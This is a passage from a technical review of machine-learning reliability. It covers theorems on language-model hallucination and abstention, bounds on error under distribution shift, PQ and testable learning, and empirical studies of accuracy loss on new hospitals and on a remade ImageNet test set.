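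We list all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and then list all possible questions. We define $f$ so that its answer to question 1 differs from the first model's answer, its answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on. The table shows the start of such a construction.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
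| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer under $f$ | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If the questions allow more than two answers, we can make every model fail infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input, which covers all existing language models.

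The construction starts with a list of models and then defines the correct answers, given by the function $f$, to contradict them. Because $f$ is computable, some program answers every question correctly, but that program isn't on the list. The birthdays of the hospital's patients, by contrast, were not chosen to contradict a model. Some of the concrete examples are also tasks that no software could complete, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. At length 50 there are about $10^{15}$ such strings.

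Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computing power, or models that can draw on outside knowledge of $f$. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They still conclude that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. That may be good advice, but the theorem is weak support for it, because the theorem would also hold for a model that erred once in a trillion questions.

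Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many failing inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if input $i$, counting from 0, has probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$, a model that fails on every input from number 20 onwards answers fewer than one in a million questions wrongly.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can reach any such target by using a "rote memoriser", which stores the answer to every input in the training data and returns a blank for everything else. With enough data, it stores nearly every input that is likely to come up. This takes an enormous amount of data, since there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. They also show that no method could use much less data without making assumptions about the truth, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. Their work shows that the diagonal construction can't explain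 the hallucinations people meet in practice, but not how to train a model without them.

The memoriser is also consistent with the one-off theorem. It succeeds by making the missing mass almost zero, which makes the lower bound on the error rate almost zero too.

### A theorem about excess confidence

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) presents a further result, which has limited practical force despite the alarming title. It treats a language model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge. When the bidders compete over the same fact, no method of combining their contributions can have all four of these properties: reporting their knowledge truthfully, adding no confidence beyond what they supplied, keeping every relevant component contributing, and giving the best available answer.

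Another version of the theorem applies to transformers, the network design behind most language models. A transformer adds up its components' scores for each possible next word and converts the totals into probabilities. Suppose there are two possible words, and each of two components alone would give the right one a probability of 60%. Adding their scores gives it 69%. The theorem is, in effect, that this combined probability is always higher than the product of the separate ones, which here is 36%. But 69% is exactly right if the components hold independent evidence. The gap also exists when the components favour the wrong word, and its size changes if an analyst divides the same network into components differently, even though the output stays the same.

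In Karpowicz's theorem, hallucination means excess confidence, which may accompany a correct answer. Karpowicz therefore says that the theorem does not prove the output false. The hospital can't use it to work out how many birthdays the model will get wrong.

### Why a model need not hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues deny that their theorem makes hallucination an inherent defect of language models. The theorem subtracts $\delta$ from its floor on the error rate, so a model with a large enough $\delta$ can have an error rate of zero. If later training makes the model in the 1,000-patient example write "I don't know" instead of guessing about the 200 absent patients, it makes no false statements. But it also no longer matches its training texts, because it gives 20% of its probability to a sentence that they never contain. That makes $\delta$ 20 percentage points, which cancels the floor. OpenAI's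 *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining texts would not have the same effect. The one-off theorem already allows for abstentions in the data. A calibrated model can match how often "I don't know" appears in those texts without abstaining on the particular questions it can't answer. The later training has to teach it to abstain on those questions.

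Kalai and Vempala had also warned against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They note that training after pretraining tends to reduce both hallucination and calibration, and they illustrate this with OpenAI's charts for GPT-4. On a multiple-choice test, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning than before. The charts are only suggestive, because they measure a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem.

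Miscalibration can reduce false statements even when a model never declines to answer. Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models favour the repeated facts more than their true frequency justified. False statements fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tried. The method concentrates probability on well-learned facts, so it probably helps less when a nurse asks about a patient who isn't in the data.

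Even if later training can remove these errors, finished models still make them. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for declining to answer.

Abstention lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. A system that always abstains never errs but is useless, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how much a system that never errs can still answer. Take a formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. It proves some statements, refutes others, and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it is free to abstain on the rest. The "yes" answers of such a program would form a computable set that contained every provable statement and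 no refutable one, and logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles.

This result covers the worst case and doesn't give an error rate. Developers could add the right answers for any finite number of those statements. The result also doesn't apply to some theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true. The hospital's problem is easier still, because a program can look up a patient's date of birth and write "not on file" when there is none. That program answers every such question that the records can answer, and is wrong only where the records are wrong.

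The vendor can therefore reasonably promise a model that gives almost no false birthdays, if the model can check the records or decline to answer. But OpenAI points out that some questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or ability to search, so the vendor can't promise a correct answer to every question.

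## Judging what can be promised when new data differ from the training data

The vendor's X-ray network will process images from patients and scanners that its developers never sampled. Any limit the vendor promises on $\Delta$, the change in error from the training distribution $P$ to the new distribution $Q$, depends on an assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

### Two worlds with the same training data

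All the training images come from one hospital, where the emergency scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image it takes. By chance, every patient with a collapsed lung went through that scanner and nobody else did. Each training image of a collapse therefore shows both a thin line in the chest and the mark, and the other images show neither. A second hospital, whose scanners print no marks, then uses the network. Of its 100,000 images a year, 5,000 show the thin line.

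Two worlds fit these facts. In one, the line is the edge of a collapsed lung, and the 5,000 patients need treatment. In the other, the lines at the second hospital are folds of skin, which can look like the edge of a lung, and none of the 5,000 has a collapse. As with the infant X-rays, any training method produces the same network in both worlds. If it flags a share $p$ of the 5,000 images, it misses $5{,}000(1-p)$ collapses in the first world and raises $5{,}000p$ false alarms in the second. The two error counts add up to 5,000, so the network makes at least 2,500 errors in one of the worlds. Another million images from the first hospital wouldn't help, because none of them would show a line without a mark.

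### Shortcuts and underspecification

The rules "flag the line" and "flag the mark" both fit the training data perfectly. The mark is a shortcut, and in the first scenario a network that relies on it will miss every collapse at the second hospital.

A few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study a model with one feature that always agrees with the right answer and another whose rate of disagreement varies between settings. If the mark disagrees with the diagnosis in 2% of training images, a rule that reads only the mark is wrong on 2% of them. At a hospital where the mark disagrees 90% of the time, the same rule is wrong on 90% of images. Every combination of line and mark occurs in training, and only the frequencies change.

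Their theorem concerns a training objective that rewards a network for keeping the classes well separated internally. A network that uses only the shortcut can score arbitrarily close to the maximum while its error in use approaches 100%. The reliable feature still scores slightly higher, so the theorem doesn't show that training must settle on the shortcut. But something like this seems to have happened when Zhou and colleagues used the objective to train a network on bird photographs, with 95% of the waterbirds pictured against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The network recognised only 10.9% of waterbirds pictured against land.

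Ordinary testing can't show which feature a network uses. If developers train the same design twice from different random starting values, one network may use the line and the other the mark, yet both may err on 2% of test images. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called such training underspecified because the data and the method don't determine which of several equally good networks will result, and those networks can behave very differently in use.

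The hospital can look for this problem without any new labels. It can paint out the mark and see whether the answers change, or run both versions on its own images. If the two versions disagree on 12% of the images, exactly one is wrong on each of those, so the worse version is wrong on at least 6% of all the images. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, since both versions may have learned the same shortcut.

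### A bound on the error in use

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, it states that for every rule $f$ in the set $\mathcal{H}$ that the network can represent,

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The first term is the error on the training distribution, which a test set estimates.

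The second term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)$, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can differ between inputs from $P$ and inputs from $Q$. Each pair of rules has a gap between these two rates, and the term is the largest gap over all pairs. In the scanner example, the line rule and the mark rule never disagree on training images but disagree on 5% of the new ones, so this term is 5 percentage points.

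The last term, the joint error $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_P(h) + R_Q(h)$ that any rule $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. It is small if one rule has low error under both $P$ and $Q$.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest joint error. The network can be wrong on a new image only if $h^*$ is wrong there or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $Q$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on $P$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$. On $P$ they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

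In the scanner example, $R_P$ is zero for both the line rule and the mark rule. The joint error is also zero in both worlds, because the line rule is always right in the first and the mark rule is always right in the second. The bound is therefore 5%. That bound is correct but not very reassuring, since a network that missed every collapse at the second hospital would also have an error rate of 5%.

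Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the divergence. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, explain that it depends on how well a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 52% gives a divergence term of 4 points ($2 \times 0.52 - 1$), and an accuracy of 96.5% gives 93 points. The estimate also depends on which classifiers are allowed. In one of the survey's illustrations, a straight line can't separate the two samples but a curved boundary can. A large network can probably tell images from two hospitals' scanners apart quite easily, and the bound is then close to or above 100% whatever the true error. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, argue that such bounds are probably vacuous in practice.

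Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new hospital. If developers have some, they can train on a weighted mixture of old and new images, with weights based on a related bound. When the divergence term is 4 points and the joint error is 5, the suggested weight for the old images is zero once there are more than about 120 labelled new images per unit of capacity.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

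Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the right answer for each image stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that this assumption doesn't guarantee that a network will cope with the new data, even combined with either a small divergence or a small joint error. The result applies to every learning method that has no labelled examples from the new distribution.

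The scanner example shows what can go wrong when the joint error is small and the divergence is large. Suppose the second hospital sends only those of its images that have a line and no mark. Within each world, the right answer for such an image never changes, so covariate shift holds, and the joint error is still zero. But in one of the worlds, the network is now wrong on at least half of the new images.

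The divergence can be small even when the joint error is large. Suppose each image is described by a single brightness reading from 1 to 1,000, and the network can only choose a cut-off. The training images all have even readings, and those above 500 show a collapse. The new images all have odd readings, and they follow the same rule in one possible world and the opposite rule in another. Two cut-offs disagree only on the readings between them, and any such range contains almost the same share of the even readings as of the odd ones, so the divergence term is at most 0.2 percentage points. The covariate shift assumption holds in both worlds because no reading occurs in both sets of images. Yet any network is again wrong on at least half the new images in one of the worlds. The example is artificial, but it shows that two sets of images can be almost indistinguishable by any available rule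 and still need different answers.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related and with a small set of rules that contains a perfect one for the new task. Most of these examples can be unlabelled images from the new hospital, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

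It can be unclear whether covariate shift holds. In the scanner example, the training distribution gives images of a line without a mark zero probability, so it doesn't determine a right answer that could be compared between the hospitals. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined in such cases. The paper's alternative measure matches new images with similar training images and compares their labels. Developers can estimate it, but they need labels from both hospitals, and the resulting error bound assumes that the network's output changes only gradually as the image changes.

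### Conditions that the training data lack

A network trained on chest scans from before 2019 has seen no cases of COVID-19. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats such changes as switches between an ordinary regime and a crisis. If crisis cases make up a share $\pi$ of the training distribution and $c$ of the cases in use, then

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = (c - \pi)\,\big(R_{\text{crisis}}(f) - R_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

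For example, a network trained without any epidemic images might misread 4% of ordinary images and 24% of epidemic images. If a tenth of all images come from the epidemic, the network will misread 6% of all images.

Poudel also proves a lower bound for networks trained only on ordinary cases. The proof compares two possible worlds that agree on those cases but differ on some crisis cases, so the training data can't show which world is real. In at least one of them, the network's error exceeds the best possible error by at least $c$ times the divergence term between the regimes, however many ordinary cases the developers collect. With $c$ at 10% and a divergence term of 50 points, that is 5 percentage points. This assumes that the network gives the same answer to all the disputed cases; answering them at random would halve the worst case. Once the training data include some crisis cases, the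 unavoidable excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the effective number of examples, which is smaller than the actual number because successive cases tend to come from the same regime.

Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of data from ten stock indices, with models that predicted whether prices would rise or fall the next day. A penalty calculated from the actual share of crisis days in the later period had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the change in error. Some of that correlation follows from the formula, since the same difference in crisis shares appears in both quantities. The more useful finding is that a penalty calculated from the training period alone had a correlation of only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Classifiers could distinguish crisis days from calm ones very well, but the training data didn't show how many crisis days the later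 period would contain.

The worst case is an adversary who chooses the inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an adversary who finds a single input on which a network errs can submit it repeatedly. A network that errs on one input in a million under $P$ can then be wrong every time, so a low average error gives no protection if the network must always answer. Training against slight alterations of ordinary inputs addresses only part of the problem, because the adversary may send something very different.

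### Reweighting and stable features

If each kind of new image also occurs in the training data, developers can correct for a change in the mix. They weight each old example by $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. Under covariate shift, the weighted average error on old examples equals the expected error on new ones:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

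In the earlier example, 80% of the clinic's patients are older, compared with 20% at the training hospital, so older patients' images have a weight of 4 and younger patients' images a weight of 0.25. With error rates of 10% for older patients and 2% for younger ones, the weighted error is $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 4 \times 10\% = 8.4\%$. This is the clinic's true error rate, and the developers can calculate it without any labels from the clinic.

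The estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on relatively few older patients. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 10,000 test images are equivalent to only about 3,100 here. Training also needs more data. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a guarantee whose learning term grows $k$-fold if some images are up to $k$ times as common in use as in training. For a line without a mark, $P(x)$ is zero, so no weight exists. Ben David and colleagues also describe pairs of tasks that a developer couldn't distinguish using only the inputs, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

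Other methods look for features whose link with the right answer is the same everywhere, ideally because it is causal. Developers train on data from several hospitals and look for an internal representation for which the same final rule is best at all of them. This can expose the mark if it goes with collapsed lungs at some hospitals and healthy lungs at others. But if the mark agrees with the diagnosis 99%, 98% and 97% of the time at three training hospitals, "follow the mark" is the best way to use it at all three. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding such a requirement to their objective still allows almost total failure when the link reverses, for any finite number of training settings. Adding hospitals therefore helps only if the best way to use the mark differs among them.

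Developers can also rescale a network's internal values so that their averages and spreads on new images match those from training. Burns and Steinhardt found that this raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The same rescaling lowered accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8% on a different set of photographs whose borders they had blacked out.

Rescaling a network's scores to restore their old average can also fail under label shift, when the share of patients with a condition changes. Suppose a network gives each patient a score and flags anyone above zero. Scores average 2 for patients with a collapse and −2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the network errs on 2.3% of patients. If the share with a collapse falls from a half to an eighth, the overall average falls from 0 to −1.5. Rescaling then adds 1.5 to every score,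 which raises the healthy patients' average to −0.5. The network now flags 31% of healthy patients and errs on 27% of all patients. Without rescaling, it would still have erred on only 2.3%.

### Answering only where the data support an answer

A network that may decline to answer can have a guarantee under any covariate shift. Goldwasser and colleagues define PQ learning, named after the two distributions. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$, and it produces a network together with a rule for when to abstain. With high probability, these must satisfy

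$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{abstains}] + \Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{answers and is wrong}] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The definition limits the abstention rate on the old distribution, $P$, because no fixed limit is possible on the new one, $Q$. If every new image is unlike anything in training, the network may have to abstain on all of them. The abstention rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images.

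The algorithm first trains a network in the ordinary way, then searches for another rule that agrees with the network on the training images but disagrees on many of the new ones. The network abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search repeats until it finds no such rule. In the scanner example, if the network has learned the mark rule, the search finds the line rule, which gives a different answer on the 5,000 images with a line and no mark. The network passes these to a radiologist and answers "no collapse" for the other 95,000, which is right whichever rule is correct.

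This works because the true rule is one of the candidates. The true rule agrees with the training labels, so if the network were still wrong on many of the new images it answers, the search would find the true rule and continue. The search removes few old images, since each rule it finds agrees with the network on the training data. The search must also end soon, because each round removes a substantial share of the new images.

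The PQ guarantee requires that the right answers follow one unchanged rule from a set of limited capacity $d$. It also takes more data than ordinary learning. With $n$ examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed bound $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Ordinary learning achieves about $d/n$ when the distribution stays the same and some rule is perfect. If $d/n$ is 0.01%, the PQ bound is about 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better under their definition. If even the best rule has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below roughly $\sqrt{\eta}$, so an $\eta$ of 1% can raise that limit to about 10%.

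Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by counting each abstention as a fixed fraction of an error and limiting the average total. If passing an image to a radiologist counts as a tenth of an error, and the total variation distance is 5 points, the shift adds at most the equivalent of half a percentage point of errors. The remaining term shrinks like $d/n$, as in ordinary learning. The method chooses when to abstain by minimising the worst total that could result if any rule that fits the training labels might be the true one.

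Both methods have to see a batch of new images before deciding when to abstain, because a repeated image may look normal on its own and only the batch shows how common it is. The methods may also abstain mostly on patients from groups that are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues say that PQ learning should not be used in such cases and that it is better to collect more diverse data.

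### Rejecting the whole new dataset

Testable learning lets the learner refuse a new dataset. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) requires two conditions to each hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the dataset, its network must have a low error rate on it, and if the new inputs come from the training distribution, the learner must accept. One of the paper's tests compares averages of the input features, and of products of a few features, between the old and new data. The paper also proves that when no rule is perfect on both distributions, any method's error guarantee must include an additional term proportional to the joint error $\lambda$.

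The vendor could run such a test before installing the network at each hospital. But Goel, Shetty and colleagues note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) that the earlier algorithms may reject everything because of a tiny shift. Their versions accept a shift of up to about the size of the target error. They also give the first reasonably fast PQ learners for several kinds of rule, on the assumption that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as the bell curve.

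Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that abstaining on single images is about as hard computationally as rejecting a whole dataset, when nothing is assumed about the training distribution. This is surprising because abstaining on single images looks like a much finer skill. Researchers already knew that a PQ learner, which abstains on single images, can serve as a testable learner, which can reject the whole dataset. The new proof shows how to turn a testable learner into a PQ learner.

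If the testable learner accepts, its network can answer every image. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of new images from a batch of old ones. As new images replace the old ones one at a time, the chance of rejection rises from low to high over $m$ replacements, so at least one replacement must raise it by on the order of $1/m$. That replacement gives a weak test for whether a single image is old or new. The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the possible images into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only new images, and uses the learner's network in regions where the learner accepts. The remaining regions contain almost no new images, so errors there hardly matter.

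Because of this equivalence, testable learning must be as computationally hard as PQ learning, which was already known to be hard even for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. Fast methods therefore need either an assumption about the training inputs or a way to ask for labels on inputs the learner chooses. Klivans and Patel's team show that asking for such labels is enough for weighted-sum rules.

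*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends fast PQ learning to many more kinds of rule, provided that extreme values are rare enough in the training data. Its bound on errors in use is higher when even the best rules make mistakes. Suppose the rule with the smallest joint error and the rule with the smallest training error both err on 0.1% of training images, and the network may abstain on at most 5% of images like those in training. The bound then includes $(0.1\% + 0.1\%)/0.05$, or 4 percentage points. None of this work shows that X-rays meet the assumptions about training inputs, or that the rule a large network has to learn is of a kind the guarantees cover.

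### Which assumptions the hospital can test

Before the hospital relies on any of these guarantees, it needs to know which assumptions it can check with unlabelled images from its own patients.

| Guarantee | Assumption | What unlabelled new images can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on error in use | One rule does well on both old and new images | The divergence, but not the joint error |
| Reweighting | Right answers are unchanged, and every kind of new image occurs in training | Whether the images overlap, at least roughly |
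| Stable features | A link that holds at all the training hospitals also holds at this one | Whether the feature is present, but not whether the link holds |
| PQ learning | Right answers follow one unchanged rule from a limited set | How often the network will abstain |
| Testable learning | One rule does well on both old and new images; fast methods also need suitable training inputs | Whether the dataset passes the test |

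Unlabelled images don't reveal concept shift, so a PQ learner wouldn't abstain in response to the hospital changing what counts as a collapse. Labels from the hospital's own radiologists would reveal the change. They would also let the hospital estimate an upper limit on the joint error, $R_P(f) + R_Q(f)$ for the network being tested. But the same labels would give an estimate of $R_Q(f)$ itself, so the hospital would no longer need the bound for patients like the ones it had sampled.

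## Measuring how far accuracy falls on new data

The hospital would have to pay its radiologists for those labels, and it wants a rough estimate of the network's error rate first. The vendor can provide one by testing the network at hospitals that contributed no training data.

### Holding out whole hospitals, years and regions

Developers usually build a test set by picking images at random from their collection. If the collection contains X-rays from eight hospitals, the test set will too, and a network that relies on one scanner's mark can still score well because the same mark appears in the test images. Random picking can also put one X-ray of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. For a harder test, developers train the network on seven of the hospitals and test it on the eighth, then repeat this with each hospital in turn. They can do the same with regions, or with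 years, by training on images up to 2024 and testing on those from 2025.

The precision of such a test depends mainly on the number of hospitals. Suppose the network's detection rates at the eight hospitals average 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If rates across hospitals roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the rate at a ninth hospital is about 78% to 98%.

An average can also hide low accuracy for one group of patients. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, trained an ordinary network on records from intensive-care patients. It was right for 80.0% of patients overall but for only 72.1% of the worst-served group, with patients grouped by race and gender combined. On a registry of heart patients from several countries, the figures were 95.1% and 93.3%. A test report should therefore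 give the worst group's result beside the average.

The worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance. If the network's true detection rate is 90% in each of 20 groups, and the test includes 50 collapses per group, the lowest measured rate will still average about 81%. The hospital should retest any surprisingly bad group on new images before concluding anything about it.

The group that matters may be one that nobody thought to list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that training a network to protect a list of known groups either has nothing to gain over ordinary training or may cause more errors on at least one group left off the list. Their method looks for patterns in the cases where the network gave the right answer a low probability. It raised the worst group's accuracy on the intensive-care records by 6.1 points without using group labels. The hospital can do something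 similar by asking a radiologist to check whether the missed collapses have something in common, such as a portable scanner.

### The same network where collapsed lungs are rarer

Some changes in performance need no new test, because the hospital can calculate them. If a share $\pi$ of images show a collapse, and the network finds a share $s$ of collapses and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the other images, then

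$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, the formula gives the fall from 49% to 15% after the same network was moved from the emergency department, where 5% of images show a collapse, to routine check-ups, where 1% do.

The overall error rate, however, is lower on check-up images, at 5.05% compared with 5.25% in the emergency department. On 100,000 check-up images, the network misses 100 collapses and raises 4,950 false alarms. A report that gave only accuracy would show a slight improvement, even though an alarm is about a third as likely to be right at a check-up as in the emergency department.

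A tester should therefore report $s$ and $f$ separately, so that each hospital can use its own value of $\pi$. If the formula then gives 15% as the share of alarms that are right, but only 8% are, $s$ or $f$ must have changed too. That could easily happen at routine check-ups, where the collapses are probably smaller.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech and colleagues (2018) ran a test of this kind in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on unused X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

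A network's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The likely reason is that the network used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify an image's hospital with more than 99.9% accuracy. When Zech and colleagues chose subsets of the images in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's AUC rose on new images from those two hospitals but not on images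 from Indiana.

Training a network at many hospitals does not prove that it will work anywhere, though a vendor might claim that it does. This result shows how pooling data from different hospitals can make accuracy on new data worse. Pooling made it useful for the network to learn which hospital each case came from, and doing so raised its score on the ordinary test.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks that treated groups of patients almost equally on data like the training data, but this fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. Networks whose internal values revealed less about patients' demographic features tended to be fairer there. A network's accuracy on its worst group at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of its worst-group accuracy at another.

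### Remaking the ImageNet test set

Hospitals differ in so many ways that some fall in accuracy is unsurprising. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the fall on new data that differed as little as possible from the original. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues remade its test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to select the correctly labelled ones. They then drew 10,000 of the photographs that passed. They also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

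Every model did worse on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses, the drop was equal to about five years of progress in the field.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Sampling error on 10,000 images is far too small to account for the fall. Another suspect was ten years of choosing models by their scores on the old test set. But then the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to

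$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

so each extra point on the old test set was worth 1.11 points on the new one. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points, and the best model lost 10.7.

The remaining explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recovered the old accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidate photographs. The strictness of data cleaning can therefore change measured accuracy as much as years of better models did. If the vendor's staff removed blurred or doubtful X-rays before testing, the hospital should ask how many, since its own patients' X-rays will include such images.

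### When accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

The ImageNet models ranked in almost the same order by accuracy on the new photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this holds. For each of several pairs of datasets, they trained many models on the old data, measured each model's accuracy on the old and new data, and plotted one against the other. The study included more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from classical methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, to modern networks.

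The points lay close to a straight line once the researchers stretched both axes, so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than a step from 60% to 61%. If $A_P$ and $A_Q$ are a model's accuracies on the old and new data, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy to a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line explained at least 99% of the variation for the remade versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It explained 98% in a test that combined two of the designs above, where models learned from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and the researchers scored them on images from 2016 to 2018, in whichever region they did worst. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

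This pattern is much more useful in practice than the bounds from learning theory. Suppose the hospital had tested several networks on its own labelled images, and plotting those results against the vendor's test results gave a straight line. The hospital could then predict how another network would do on its images from the vendor's test alone.

The pattern doesn't always hold, and one exception is medical. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumour tissue on slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staining and imaging differed. Among models that were right on 95% of slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread, but artificially varying the training images reduced it considerably. Chest X-rays from a new scanner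 seem closer to this case than to the remade ImageNet.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels together with many irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on old data have lower accuracy on new data. To fit a mislabelled X-ray, for example, a network has to use details unrelated to the lungs. Relying on these details may cause few errors on images from the same hospital, but it can cause many where the details vary more.

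Accuracies on familiar and new data can also appear to fall on a line because many models give the same answer in every case. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict from US survey data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested 4,615 configurations on people from the same state and from others. When they first converted the data with a language model, many of the resulting models gave everyone the same answer, which inflated the correlation. In the X-ray example, a network that always answers "no collapse" is right on 95% of images in the emergency department and 99% at check-ups. A hundred such networks would all fall on the same point of the plot, and a few weaker networks elsewhere would be enough to produce a strong correlation. Reporting the detection rate would reveal the problem, because it is zero for all hundred.

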